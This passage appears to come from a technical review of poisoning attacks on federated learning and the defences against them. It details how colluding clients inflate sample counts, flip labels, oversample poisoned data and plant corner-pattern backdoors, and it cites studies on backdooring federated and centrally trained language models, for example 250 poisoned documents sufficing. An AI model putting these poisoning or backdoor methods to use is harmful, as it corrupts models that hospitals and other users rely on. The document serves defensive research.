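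Label flipping is a fairly crude attack, which makes such mistakes more likely. The colluders train normally on false labels, so their updates need not be any further from the rest than the ship client's. In the non-IID test on CIFAR-10, FedRA was least accurate when the colluders declared only their true mean and most accurate when they exaggerated most. This fits the explanation, since a more extreme count makes a colluder easier to tell from an honest client with unusual data.

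### Estimating the count from the gradients

FedDua, the method of Wu and colleagues from the previous section, checks only the client's declared count, by comparing it with an estimate from the client's gradients. If the declared count doesn't fit the estimate, the server warns the client and uses the estimate instead. The server can exclude a client that persists.

FedDua improved accuracy by 3.17% on average in tests on CIFAR-10 and two sets of medical images, where one client tripled its reported count. It added less than 10% to the client's computation.

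A reliable estimate of each client's count would remove most of what colluders gain from false counts. Because the server checks each client separately, colluders can hide an overstatement by dividing it among themselves only if each client's part is small enough to pass as estimation error. If the server had to tolerate errors of 30%, a tenth of the clients could raise their combined share from 10% to about 13%, well below the 60% or more in Yi and colleagues' tests.

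However, FedDua would not stop a client with poisoned data. If someone flips the labels in a hospital's records, the hospital's software still trains normally and reports the true count. The estimate matches that count, so the poisoned update gets its full weight. Wu and colleagues say their method deals only with false counts and leave data quality to future work. An estimate based on training steps also cannot distinguish a thousand different records from a hundred records copied ten times.

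A client that controls its own software could also falsify the average gradient and the correction factor that the estimate relies on. The simulated cheating client falsified only its count, so the 3.17% figure is weak evidence about an attacker who falsifies all three.

### When the server cannot see individual updates

FedRA needs every client's update and FedDua needs every client's gradient, but many federations are designed so that the server never sees either. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets a server learn the sum of its clients' values without learning any single value. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, designed a version for phones because an update from a keyboard model could reveal which words a person had typed.

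In the basic scheme, every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its value and the other subtracts. In the toy federation, A, B and C want to send their sample counts of 10, 30 and 60. They do all arithmetic modulo 1,000, so only the last three digits matter. A and B agree on 500, A and C on 200, and B and C on 900.

| Client | Calculation | What the server receives |
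|---|---|---|
| A | 10 + 500 + 200 | 710 |
| B | 30 − 500 + 900 | 430 |
| C | 60 − 200 − 900 | 960 |

The three numbers add up to 2,100, which is 100 modulo 1,000. This is the correct total because the random numbers cancel. None of the three messages reveals anything about the count behind it. The full protocol does this for every parameter in the model and still works if some phones drop out halfway.

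FedAvg works under secure aggregation because the server needs only the sum of the clients' sample counts and the sum of their updates, after each client has multiplied its update by its count. Dividing the second sum by the first gives the weighted average. But secure aggregation hides the individual counts as well as the updates, so the server can't cap the counts, compare them with the updates or estimate them from gradients. *CQSA* (2026), a proposal for secure aggregation, acknowledges that hiding individual updates limits the server's ability to detect Byzantine clients.

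In practice the server may see totals for groups of clients, not just one grand total. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), which describes Google's production system for phones, explains that the computation needed for secure aggregation grows with the square of the number of users. Google therefore limited secure aggregation, when it was used, to groups of at most a few hundred devices, and added up the group totals without secure aggregation. A count of 10 million would stand out in a group's total, but ten colluders claiming 144 samples each would be much harder to notice. In a group of 100 clients that average 16 samples, they would raise the total from 1,600 to 2,880, and a single honest client with 2,000 samples would raise it further.

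Newer protocols can enforce limits on values that stay hidden. In *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025), each client sends a cryptographic proof that its hidden input lies within a permitted range, and the server removes clients whose proofs fail. Such a limit could cover the sample count as well as the update. Colluding malicious clients can then affect the sum only by sending false values inside the range. This does not stop the attack in this section, because a range wide enough for an honest client with 8,933 samples also allows colluders to declare 2,017.

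### Colluders whose updates are too alike

*The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2020) presents FoolsGold, a method that reduces the weight of clients whose updates are too similar, whereas FedRA and Krum look for updates that are far from the rest. Sybils are fake clients run by one attacker. If they all train towards the same false goal, their updates should point in nearly the same direction, while those of honest clients with different data should differ more.

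In FoolsGold, the server adds up each client's updates over all rounds so far and compares each pair of these histories by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Each client's weight is roughly one minus its highest similarity to any other client. A correction protects honest clients that happen to resemble a colluder, and a final step pushes the weights towards zero or one, so that a large group can't gather influence from many small weights. FoolsGold does not use sample counts, so a client gains nothing by overstating them.

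In one experiment, ten honest clients each held all the training images of a single digit. Up to nine colluders then joined, each with the same set of 1s labelled as 7s. Plain averaging began to fail as soon as the colluders outnumbered the one honest client that held 1s. Multi-Krum did especially badly because it removed honest clients, whose updates were scattered, while the colluders' updates were close together. FoolsGold kept the attack success rate low with nine colluders and also withstood 990 colluders against the same ten honest clients.

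FoolsGold was weakest against a lone attacker, because there are no accomplices sending similar updates. Fung and colleagues therefore suggest combining it with Multi-Krum. They also assume that the federation does not use secure aggregation.

Colluders who can alter only their data struggle to evade FoolsGold. Fung and colleagues varied how much ordinary data the colluders mixed with their falsely labelled data, and how much the honest clients' data overlapped. The attack success rate stayed below 1% in every combination. They also found that colluders who write their own updates can make them less alike, and that enough colluders could defeat FoolsGold this way.

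In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) saw both outcomes in a simulated federation of ten hospitals, which trained a model to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. Fake clients joined, trained on real records with inverted labels, and declared the average sample count of the honest clients, so their counts did not distinguish them. Tertulino and colleagues measured the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a patient who died above one who survived. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and FedAvg without an attack gave 0.874.

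| Fake clients | Their share of clients | FedAvg | FoolsGold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 0.741 | 0.893 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.892 |

With ten fake clients, FedAvg's model ranked most pairs of patients in the wrong order. FoolsGold gave the fake clients less than 4% of the weight in every round.

The result reversed when the fake clients sent random updates that differed enough from one another. The honest hospitals' updates were now more alike than the fake ones, because they reflected the same clinical patterns. Within 16 rounds FoolsGold had moved all the weight to five fake clients, and the AUC fell to 0.464.

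Honest clients can send dissimilar updates even when their data are similar. *Shielding Federated Learning* (2022) reports that the cosine similarity between honest updates fell sharply towards zero after several rounds, although the clients had IID data and datasets of equal size. As a model nears its best fit, the gradients shrink and mostly noise remains. That finding concerns updates from a single round, whereas FoolsGold compares sums over many rounds, which still contain the common direction from early training. Honest clients can also send similar updates when their data differ. In one run, the simulated hospitals' death rates ranged from 0.11% to 10.5%, yet their updates were more similar to one another than the fake clients' updates were.

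Tertulino and colleagues' defence admits only hospitals that hold a credential from a licensing authority. It kept out every fake client, but it can't stop real hospitals from colluding, and large ones can do damage without overstating their counts. When the two largest hospitals inverted their labels and declared their true counts, FedAvg's AUC in three runs was 0.810, 0.219 and 0.204. With the coordinate-wise median in place of the weighted average, the AUC stayed at 0.893.

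## Poisoned samples given extra weight inside an honest count

A client that declares its true sample count can still choose how much weight each sample gets in its own training. In oversampling, a malicious client counts its poisoned samples several times and its other samples once. The declared count stays the same, so the server has no false count to correct.

Shah and Ghosh (2026), in *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs*, combined oversampling with label flipping to attack an image generator and derived a formula for the effect. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which turns random noise into images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell those images from real ones. In a conditional GAN, both networks also receive a label, so a user can ask for a 2 or a dog. Jin and Li (2022) had already poisoned a federated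 GAN in *Backdoor Attack is A Devil in Federated GAN-based Medical Image Synthesis*, corrupting a generator of medical images with a trigger smaller than 0.5% of the image.

In Shah and Ghosh's experiments, 50 clients trained a conditional GAN with FedAvg, and the server used no defence. Malicious clients relabelled all their images of one class, the source class, as another, the target class. They relabelled 3s as 2s on FEMNIST (handwritten characters in 62 classes, divided by writer), 3s as 8s on MNIST and cats as dogs on CIFAR-10. If the attack works on FEMNIST, a user who asks for a 2 gets an image that looks like a 3.

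### The mixture formula

The formula uses these quantities:

- $\alpha$ is the fraction of clients that are malicious. If all clients have equally large datasets, it is also their weight share.
- $p$ is the probability that a malicious client relabels a given source image. It was 1 in the experiments.
- $r$ is the number of times each of those images counts in local training. It was 1 for simple label flipping and 5 for oversampling.
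- $\Pi_s$ and $\Pi_t$ are the fractions of all data that belong to the source and target classes.
- $P_s$ and $P_t$ are the true distributions of images in the two classes.

The attack moves source images into the target class. Shah and Ghosh put the transferred mass at

$$\Delta = \alpha\, p\, r\, \Pi_s .$$

The generator then learns a mixture for the target label,

$$\tilde P_t = (1-\beta)P_t + \beta P_s, \qquad \beta = \frac{\Delta}{\Pi_t + \Delta},$$

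where $\beta$ is the contaminated fraction, the part of the target class that really consists of source images.

If 10% of clients are malicious, the ten classes are equal in size and $p = 1$, then with $r = 1$, $\Delta$ is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and $\beta$ is 0.01/0.11, or 0.091. With $r = 5$, $\Delta$ is 0.05 and $\beta$ is 0.05/0.15, or 0.333. Counting the false images five times would make a third of the target class false, although the attackers hold only a tenth of the source images.

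### What the client's weight share allows

In Shah and Ghosh's algorithm, each malicious client divides its total weighted loss by the sum of its sample weights, so source images can gain influence only if the client's other images lose it. The formula does not account for this tradeoff.

For one malicious client with ten equal classes and $r = 5$, the division works out as follows:

| Images at the malicious client | Share of samples | Weight before division | Share of local training |
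|---|---|---|---|
| Source class, labelled as target | 10% | 0.5 | 35.7% |
| True target class | 10% | 0.1 | 7.1% |
| Other eight classes | 80% | 0.8 | 57.1% |
| Total | 100% | 1.4 | 100% |

The false images count 3.57 times as much as before, because 5/1.4 is 3.57. FedAvg then gives the malicious clients 10% of the weight, so the transferred mass is 0.1 × 0.357, or 0.0357. The true target images contribute 0.9 × 0.1 from the honest clients and 0.1 × 0.071 from the malicious ones, 0.0971 in all. The contaminated fraction is

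$$\beta = \frac{0.0357}{0.0357 + 0.0971} \approx 0.27,$$

compared with 0.333 in the original formula. In general, with $Z = 1 + (r-1)\Pi_s$ as the sum of a malicious client's weights divided by its sample count,

$$\beta = \frac{\alpha p r \Pi_s}{\alpha p r \Pi_s + \Pi_t\,[(1-\alpha)Z + \alpha]} .$$

The two formulas agree when $r = 1$ or when every client is malicious. For a malicious minority, they diverge as $r$ grows:

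| $r$ | $\beta$, original formula | $\beta$, with the division |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.53 |

At $r = 100$ the original formula gives $\Delta = 1$, which would mean that clients with a tenth of the weight transfer as much mass as the whole federation holds. This is impossible. With the division, the transferred mass cannot exceed the malicious clients' share of the weight. FedAvg's weights therefore cap this kind of amplification, but a client that overstates its sample count raises the cap.

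The cap is loose for a rare class because the attackers can put their entire weight share on it. If the target class makes up 1/62 of the data and 10% of clients are malicious, they could in principle contaminate 87% of that class. The division also has less effect for a rare class. For example, with 62 equal classes and $r = 5$, $\beta$ falls only from 0.33 to 0.32.

### Copies instead of weights

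Shah and Ghosh describe the weighting as equivalent to sampling each poisoned image $r$ times. Under FedAvg, that holds only if the client takes the same number of local steps either way. A client that stored five copies of each source image would have 1.4 times as much data, so it would take 1.4 times as many steps per pass. Wang and colleagues showed that FedAvg in effect multiplies a client's weight by its number of steps. With a small learning rate, the extra steps cancel the division by 1.4, and $\beta$ returns to 0.333.

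So the original formula fits a client that trains on copies but reports its original count. Wang and colleagues' FedNova would bring $\beta$ back to 0.27, provided the server knows the true number of steps.

Lost uploads can shift the effective weights too. Weng, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity-Aware Client Sampling*, showed that a client's influence on the final model depends on its number of steps multiplied by the chance that its upload arrives. If a tenth of clients were malicious and lost no uploads, while honest clients lost a fifth of theirs, the malicious clients' effective share would be about 12%. Weng and colleagues cancel both effects by changing how often the server selects each client.

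### Linear damage, quadratic deviation

Shah and Ghosh's main theoretical claim is that the damage grows in proportion to $\beta$, while the visible deviation grows with $\beta^2$. A weak attack would then do noticeable harm but cause hardly any visible deviation.

They measure both with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. $KL(P\|Q)$ is the average, over samples from $P$, of the logarithm of how much more likely each sample is under $P$ than under $Q$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. The first lemma concerns the distance from the source class to the poisoned target class:

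$$KL(P_s\|\tilde P_t) = KL(P_s\|P_t) - \beta\,\chi^2(P_s\|P_t) + O(\beta^2).$$

Here $\chi^2(P_s\|P_t) = \int P_s^2/P_t\,dx - 1$ is another measure of how different the two classes are. As the generator's 2s come to resemble 3s, this distance shrinks, and to first order it shrinks linearly. The second lemma concerns how far the poisoned target class has moved from the true one:

$$KL(P_t\|\tilde P_t) = \frac{\beta^2}{2}\,\chi^2(P_s\|P_t) + O(\beta^3).$$

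The linear term disappears because mixing in source images makes some images more likely and others less likely, and these changes cancel to first order when averaged over the true target class.

Suppose, for example, that every image is either curved or angular, and that 80% of target images are curved but only 20% of source images are.

| $\beta$ | Curved images under the target label | $KL(P_s\|\tilde P_t)$ | $KL(P_t\|\tilde P_t)$ |
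|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.832 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 74% | 0.637 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 68% | 0.488 | 0.036 |

Doubling $\beta$ multiplies the fall in the first divergence by 1.8 and the second divergence itself by 3.6. The lemmas are correct for small $\beta$ when the generator learns the mixture, but they do not cover values like 0.83, which the experiments also reached.

### The measurements do not fit

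Judging by their FEMNIST figures, Shah and Ghosh's measurements do not seem to match the predictions, although they report a match. The last column below is an upper limit that follows from the mixture formula.

| Malicious clients | $r$ | $\beta$, original formula | $KL(P_s\|\tilde P_t)$ | $KL(P_t\|\tilde P_t)$ | Highest possible $KL(P_t\|\tilde P_t)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 220.99 | 0.38 | 0 |
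| 5 | 1 | 0.091 | 222.87 | 39.87 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.167 | 223.43 | 22.97 | 0.18 |
| 25 | 1 | 0.333 | 155.72 | 39.89 | 0.41 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.500 | 141.67 | 82.09 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.333 | 201.30 | 33.40 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.500 | 190.04 | 38.40 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.833 | 108.68 | 79.82 | 1.79 |

A deviation proportional to $\beta^2$ would grow more than thirteenfold between $\beta = 0.091$ and $\beta = 0.333$. The measured deviation was 39.87 at $\beta = 0.091$, and at $\beta = 0.333$ it was 39.89 with simple flipping and 33.40 with oversampling. Under either attack, more than 40% of the total rise had already occurred with five malicious clients.

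At that point the damage measure had not improved for the attacker. With five or ten malicious clients and simple flipping, the distance from the source class was slightly larger than without an attack. In these data, a weak attack therefore produced a large deviation and no measurable damage, which is the reverse of the claim.

The poisoned distribution contains $P_t$ with weight $1-\beta$, so no image can be more than $1/(1-\beta)$ times as likely under $P_t$ as under the mixture. Therefore $KL(P_t\|\tilde P_t)$ is at most $-\ln(1-\beta)$. This is a case of a general rule for mixtures that Rodríguez-Gálvez, Bassi and Skoglund (2020) proved in *Upper Bounds on the Generalization Error of Private Algorithms for Discrete Data*. At $\beta = 0.091$ the limit is about 0.095, but the measured value is roughly 400 times that. Either the generator did not learn the mixture, or the estimates are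 far off, or both.

There is good reason to distrust the estimates. Shah and Ghosh reduced each image to a list of features that describe the directions of its edges, then computed the estimates from distances between nearest neighbours. The estimator multiplies the average log ratio of those distances by the number of features, so with 300 features, for example, distances that were typically 14% larger would produce a divergence of about 40. *Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations* (2026) notes that such estimators are biased in finite samples and the bias typically grows with the dimension.

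Training may also have failed to produce a mixture of well-formed images. In *Robustness of Conditional GANs to Noisy Labels*, Thekumparampil, Khetan and colleagues (2018) studied centrally trained GANs on partly mislabelled data. An ideal generator would learn exactly the corrupted mixture, but they report that standard training also produces poor images. Malformed 2s would increase the deviation without looking more like 3s. Two separately trained generators might also differ considerably without poisoning, and Shah and Ghosh do not report comparing two clean ones.

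The other datasets add little independent support. In every row with malicious clients, the CIFAR-10 deviation is between 1.36 and 1.47 times the FEMNIST deviation, and the two dip at nearly all the same points. Random variation would not normally produce such similar patterns in photographs and handwriting, and the paper does not explain the similarity.

### More clients or more weight

In the mixture formula, damage depends only on $\beta$, so five clients that count their false images five times should do as much damage as 25 clients that count them once. In the FEMNIST results, the five clients reduced the distance from the source class by about 20, while the 25 clients reduced it by about 65. Correcting for the weight share explains very little of this gap, since it lowers $\beta$ only to 0.32 for 62 equal classes.

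Extra weight may lose its effect during training. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning? (2018)* found that weighting some samples more heavily changed standard classifiers early in training, but that for most weight ratios up to 256 to 1, the effect faded with further training. This result may not apply to GANs.

Spreading poison over many clients has a similar advantage in federated language models. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models across ten clients, some of which had unknowingly collected data with a backdoor. When 10% of one client's data was poisoned, which was 1% of all the data, the attack success rate stayed below 1%. With four such clients, and so 4% of all the data poisoned, it rose above 60%. When all ten clients had 2% of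 their data poisoned, it exceeded 70%, so half as much poison did at least comparable damage. Zhao and colleagues point out that the gradient from poisoned samples shrinks once a model has learned them, which would limit what a few heavily poisoned clients can add.

### What a server could notice

Shah and Ghosh's more useful evidence about detection comes from the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard score that compares generated images with real ones (lower is better). When five of the 50 clients oversampled, the overall FID on FEMNIST rose only from 28.4 to 28.6, while the FID for the target class rose from 31.7 to 47.2. A check on overall image quality would miss the attack because 61 of the 62 classes remain largely intact.

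They argue that a defender would have to watch every ordered pair of classes, which on FEMNIST means 3,782 pairs. But the FID of the target class rises whichever source class the attacker picks, so 62 scores, one per class, would be enough. The increase over the clean score was also roughly proportional to $\beta$ at first. When $\beta$ doubled from 0.333 to 0.667, the increase roughly doubled on all three datasets, whereas quadratic growth would have quadrupled it. The server would need real images of every class for comparison, which it may not have in a federation that keeps its data private.

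## A sketch classifier in which class coverage mattered more than weight

Shah and Ghosh's mixture formula assumes that malicious clients' share of the source class equals their share of all the data. Real clients hold classes in very uneven proportions, as did the clients in Perifanis and Pavlidis's simulation. There, label flipping had no effect when five malicious clients held half the total weight, but it did measurable damage when three held a third.

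### Ten clients and 12,310 sketches

The task was to sort small drawings into ten classes, including circles, donuts, stars and smiley faces. The drawings came from Quick, Draw!, a public collection that Google gathered through an online game. Perifanis and Pavlidis took a small image network pretrained on photographs and fine-tuned all of it centrally on 40,000 sketches, reaching 97.50% test accuracy.

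The federated stage began only after that, with everything frozen except the final layer, which has 12,810 of the network's 970,762 parameters. The frozen part turns each sketch into 1,280 fixed numbers, called features. The final layer scores each class with a weighted sum of those features, and the clients could change only these weights.

Each of the ten clients received a random number of sketches from a random selection of classes. It got at least 20 sketches from each of its classes, and the rest were divided among those classes in very uneven random proportions. The clients had between 1,015 and 1,890 sketches each, from seven to ten classes. After each client set aside a tenth for validation, 12,310 training sketches remained across all clients.

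The clients' training sketches were unusually hard to classify. For each class, Perifanis and Pavlidis scored at least 5,000 candidates with the centrally trained model and kept the ones with the highest loss, so that the model could still learn from the clients' data. The model classified 90.34% of these sketches correctly, compared with 97.66% of the 5,000 ordinary sketches used to measure the attacks.

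Training lasted 50 rounds. In each round, all ten clients trained with Adam for one pass over their data, and the server averaged their final layers, weighting each client by its true sample count as in FedAvg.

The circle class had 1,381 training sketches, spread very unevenly across clients. Clients 4, 5 and 8 together held 888, while clients 0, 1, 2, 8 and 9 together held only 296. Client 2 held 31 of those 296, so client 8 held at most 265, and clients 4 and 5 together held at least 623. Those two clients, with at most 27% of the weight, therefore held at least 45% of the circles.

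### Flipping circles to donuts

In the label-flipping attack, each malicious client relabelled all its circles as donuts and changed nothing else. The attack success rate is the percentage of 500 ordinary circles that the final model classified as donuts. Each row of the table is a separate run, and the class share is the fraction of all the clients' circles that the attacker relabelled.

| Malicious clients | Weight share | Circles relabelled | Class share | Attack success rate | Overall accuracy |
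|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0.60% | 97.62% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 31 | 2.2% | 0.60% | 97.64% |
| 4, 5, 8 | 34.3% | 888 | 64.3% | 12.60% | 96.48% |
| 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 | 50.1% | 296 | 21.4% | 0.60% | 97.68% |
| All ten | 100% | 1,381 | 100% | 97.80% | 87.92% |

Without an attack, the model mistook three of 500 circles for donuts, a background rate of 0.60%. Five malicious clients with half the weight did not increase that number, but three with about a third of the weight raised it to 63.

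The damage was almost entirely confined to circles. Sixty extra circle errors among 5,000 test sketches would lower overall accuracy by 1.20 percentage points, and the measured fall was 1.14. In the run where every client was malicious, the extra circle errors alone would lower accuracy by 9.72 points, and the measured fall was 9.70.

### Honest labels count only on similar inputs

Perifanis and Pavlidis explain the result through the pooled loss. With a frozen network, FedAvg approximately minimises the loss over all the clients' samples together, although the exact match holds only for a single gradient step. Consider the sketches whose features are nearly the same as those of some circle. If a fraction $q$ of them carry the label "donut" and the rest carry "circle", their average loss is

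$$-q \ln p_{\text{donut}} - (1-q)\ln p_{\text{circle}},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives each label. This is smallest when $p_{\text{donut}} = q$ and $p_{\text{circle}} = 1-q$. The model therefore answers "donut" only if more than half of the similar sketches carry that label.

The expression doesn't include the other sketches. Ten thousand correctly labelled stars and clouds don't protect the circles, because they look nothing like circles. For the same reason, the malicious clients' total weight matters only through the circles they hold. The five-client group had half the weight, but fewer than 5% of its sketches were circles, compared with about 21% in the three-client group.

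Some of the honest clients' donut sketches look like circles, so their correct labels also train the model to classify circle-like sketches as donuts, which helps the attacker. Donut was therefore probably an easier target than a class such as star would have been.

The formula correctly predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. With a class share of 64.3%, a model that fully minimised the pooled loss should classify most circles as donuts, but this one did so for only 12.60%. Training had not finished, but the rate rose by only 0.8 points in the last ten rounds, so more rounds would probably not have closed the gap quickly. The test circles were also easier than the clients' circles, and the model had already seen 403 of the 500, correctly labelled, during central fine-tuning.

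Adam may be another reason. Because its steps depend little on the size of the gradient, a client with few circles can move the circle weights nearly as far as a client with many. Each client took between eight and fourteen steps per round. The seven honest clients held only 36% of the circles but 66% of the total client weight, so their updates may have affected the averaged model more than the pooled loss implies. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

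Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, had earlier varied the share of correct labels competing with an attacker's false ones. In one of their five tasks, the attacker labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, while honest clients held none, half or 90% of these photographs with correct labels. In all five tasks, the attack weakened as the honest clients' share grew. It was still fairly strong when they held half, so an equal number of honest labels does not reliably protect a class.

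The evidence from the sketches is weaker than it looks in the table, because each configuration ran only once, with one fixed random seed, on one pair of classes. No run had a class share between 21.4% and 64.3%, so the results do not establish a threshold at one half or anywhere else in that range.

Perifanis and Pavlidis also drew each malicious group separately rather than nesting them, so the runs differ in which clients were malicious as well as in how many. This exposed the effect of class coverage. If the five-client group had included clients 4, 5 and 8, it would have held at least 64.3% of the circles, and the attack would probably have appeared to grow steadily with the number of malicious clients.

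### A class that few clients hold

If the attacker needs a majority of one class, the danger depends on how many clients hold that class. Half of the circles make up less than 6% of all the training sketches, so a client that held only those circles could control half of that class with less than 6% of the weight.

The table shows the effect of coverage in a federation of ten clients when each class is split equally among the clients that hold it. The last column gives the chance that three randomly chosen clients together hold more than half of the class.

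| Clients that hold the class | Clients needed for a majority | Chance that three random clients suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0% |
| 5 | 3 | 8% |
| 3 | 2 | 18% |
| 1 | 1 | 30% |

On average, three random clients hold 30% of the class in every row. Thin coverage does not raise that average, but it makes extreme outcomes more likely, and only a class share well above the average gives the attacker control. An attacker who knows which clients hold the class can do much better than chance. In a network of ten hospitals where one treats nearly all the cases of a rare disease, that hospital's records alone decide what the model learns about the disease. (A rare group within a common class can have equally thin coverage.)

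Weighting by sample count offers no protection here. Capping the counts, as Portnoy and colleagues proposed, would not have changed anything in the sketch federation, because all the declared counts were true and the largest client had less than twice as many sketches as the smallest.

The operator may not know which classes are at risk. Clients could report how many samples of each class they hold, but the server could not check those counts any more easily than the totals. It could try to infer them from the updates, but that would reduce privacy. In a separate test, Perifanis and Pavlidis had one client take a single gradient step on five sketches and recovered all five labels from its update, although this worked only within a narrow range of one setting. When they tried to recover label counts from the averaged updates of five or ten clients, their estimates were worse than a uniform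 guess. Hiding individual updates for privacy therefore also prevents the operator from seeing which classes are thinly covered.

### A backdoor meets less resistance

Perifanis and Pavlidis also tested a backdoor on the same clients. Each malicious client took a random 20% of its training sketches, excluding donuts, added a small white pattern to one corner of each and relabelled them as donuts. The attack success rate is the percentage of 4,500 test sketches from the other nine classes that the model classified as donuts with the pattern added.

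| Malicious clients | Triggered samples | Share of all training samples | Attack success rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 0.42% | 97.64% |
| 2 | 242 | 2.0% | 0.73% | 97.64% |
| 4, 5, 8 | 843 | 6.8% | 21.87% | 97.34% |
| 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 | 1,234 | 10.0% | 31.27% | 97.10% |
| All ten | 2,462 | 20.0% | 54.71% | 96.84% |

In this attack, the five-client group did more damage than the three-client group. No honest client holds a sketch with the pattern, so no honest sample contradicts the false label. The attacker therefore has a class share of 100% from the first triggered sample, and after that only the amount of triggered data matters. Every malicious client poisoned the same fraction of its sketches, so that amount was always a fifth of the group's weight share, and weight predicted the damage well.

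Correctly labelled data still weakened the backdoor somewhat. The frozen network extracts similar features from a star with or without a small pattern in the corner, so training on correctly labelled stars also makes the model more likely to classify triggered stars correctly. This may be why the backdoor worked on only 54.71% of the sketches even when every client was malicious. In that run, overall accuracy fell to 95.88% by round 10, then partly recovered as the final layer learned to separate triggered sketches from clean ones. The backdoor's success rates were still rising when training stopped. With five malicious clients, the rate rose from 27.31% to 31.27% in the last ten rounds.

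The sketch experiment probably understates the risk of backdoors in federations that train the whole network, because a network that can adapt its features is probably easier to attack. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) derives how strong a trigger must be when an attacker poisons a fraction $\pi$ of one class. In its simplified model, the required strength grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$ if the features are frozen and as $\pi^{-1/4}$ if the model learns them. An attacker with a hundredth of the poison therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong with frozen features, but only about three times as strong with learned ones. In the paper's tests with neural networks on three image datasets, learned features also required a weaker trigger at every poison fraction.

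The experiment also leaves open whether the number of triggered samples matters or their share of the data, because the total number of samples was the same in every run. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) separated the two in centrally trained language models. In models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor but 100 were not, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If federated models behave the same way, recruiting more honest clients will weaken a backdoor much less than the drop in the poisoned share of the data suggests. It would still help against label flipping, provided the new clients hold examples of the class under attack.

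### Replacing counts with trust scores

Perifanis and Pavlidis then replaced FedAvg with FLTrust, a rule that does not use sample counts. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) observe in *FLTrust* that a server which sees only updates cannot independently check which ones are honest, so they give it a small clean dataset, called the root dataset. About 100 examples were enough in their tests, and an operator can collect and label that many by hand.

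Each round then works as follows:

1. The clients train as usual. The server also trains a copy of the global model on the root dataset, which gives it a reference update $u_0$.
2. The server computes the cosine similarity between each client's update $u_k$ and $u_0$. This is the client's trust score $s_k$, except that a negative similarity counts as zero.
3. The server rescales every update to the length of $u_0$.
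4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\sum_k s_k\, \frac{\|u_0\|}{\|u_k\|}\, u_k}{\sum_k s_k}.$$

The third step undoes any enlargement of a client's update, so only the update's direction matters. Like FedRA, FLTrust in this form does not work under secure aggregation.

For the sketches, the root dataset was 1,000 drawings, 100 per class, left over from the central fine-tuning. Most organisations that fine-tune a model before sending it to clients could easily keep such a set. The weight columns below show the malicious clients' combined share under each rule.

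| Attack | Malicious clients | Weight, FedAvg | Weight, FLTrust | Success, FedAvg | Success, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 1 | 9.8% | 6.3% | 0.60% | 0.60% |
| Label flipping | 3 | 34.3% | 19.0% | 12.60% | 0.80% |
| Label flipping | 5 | 50.1% | 39.8% | 0.60% | 0.60% |
| Label flipping | 10 | 100% | 100% | 97.80% | 97.80% |
| Backdoor | 1 | 9.8% | 5.1% | 0.73% | 0.62% |
| Backdoor | 3 | 34.3% | 18.2% | 21.87% | 1.76% |
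| Backdoor | 5 | 50.1% | 26.6% | 31.27% | 4.02% |
| Backdoor | 10 | 100% | 100% | 54.71% | 50.20% |

FLTrust did not measurably reduce accuracy when nobody attacked. It never excluded a client, since every client had a positive trust score in every round. In the three-client flipping attack, the seven honest clients had an average score of 0.413 and the three malicious ones 0.227, which gave the malicious group 19% of the total.

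That modest cut was enough to stop the flipping attack, perhaps because it left the relabelled circles in the minority. If each circle counts in the pooled loss in proportion to its client's new weight, the relabelled share of the class falls from 64% to about 45%. This estimate is rough because it ignores the rescaling of the updates.

Perifanis and Pavlidis partly credit the rescaling for the drop in the backdoor's success rate, since that rate fell by much more than the weight did. They may be right, but success under FedAvg also rose steeply as the share of triggered data went from 2.0% to 6.8%, so a smaller weight could explain much of the drop by itself. The backdoor was slowed but not stopped, and with five malicious clients its success rate rose from 3.00% to 4.02% in the last ten rounds.

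When all ten clients were malicious, FLTrust could only redistribute weight among poisoned updates. Most of each client's data was clean, so its update still pointed partly in the reference direction and kept a positive score. Cao and colleagues prove a limit on the model's error that holds for any number of malicious clients, but they assume a strongly convex loss, one local step per round and honest data from a single distribution. The limit can also be loose when the root dataset is small.

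The malicious clients in the sketch tests altered only their data and did not try to evade FLTrust. Cao and colleagues did test attackers who tailored their updates to FLTrust. With 20% of the clients malicious, FLTrust's error rate was at most four percentage points above that of FedAvg without an attack.

### The root dataset needs coverage too

FLTrust moves part of the coverage problem from the clients to the server. If the root dataset had no circles, the server would have little basis for telling a relabelled circle from a correctly labelled one. The sketch experiment avoided this problem by using a balanced root dataset from the same source as the test sketches, which favours the defence.

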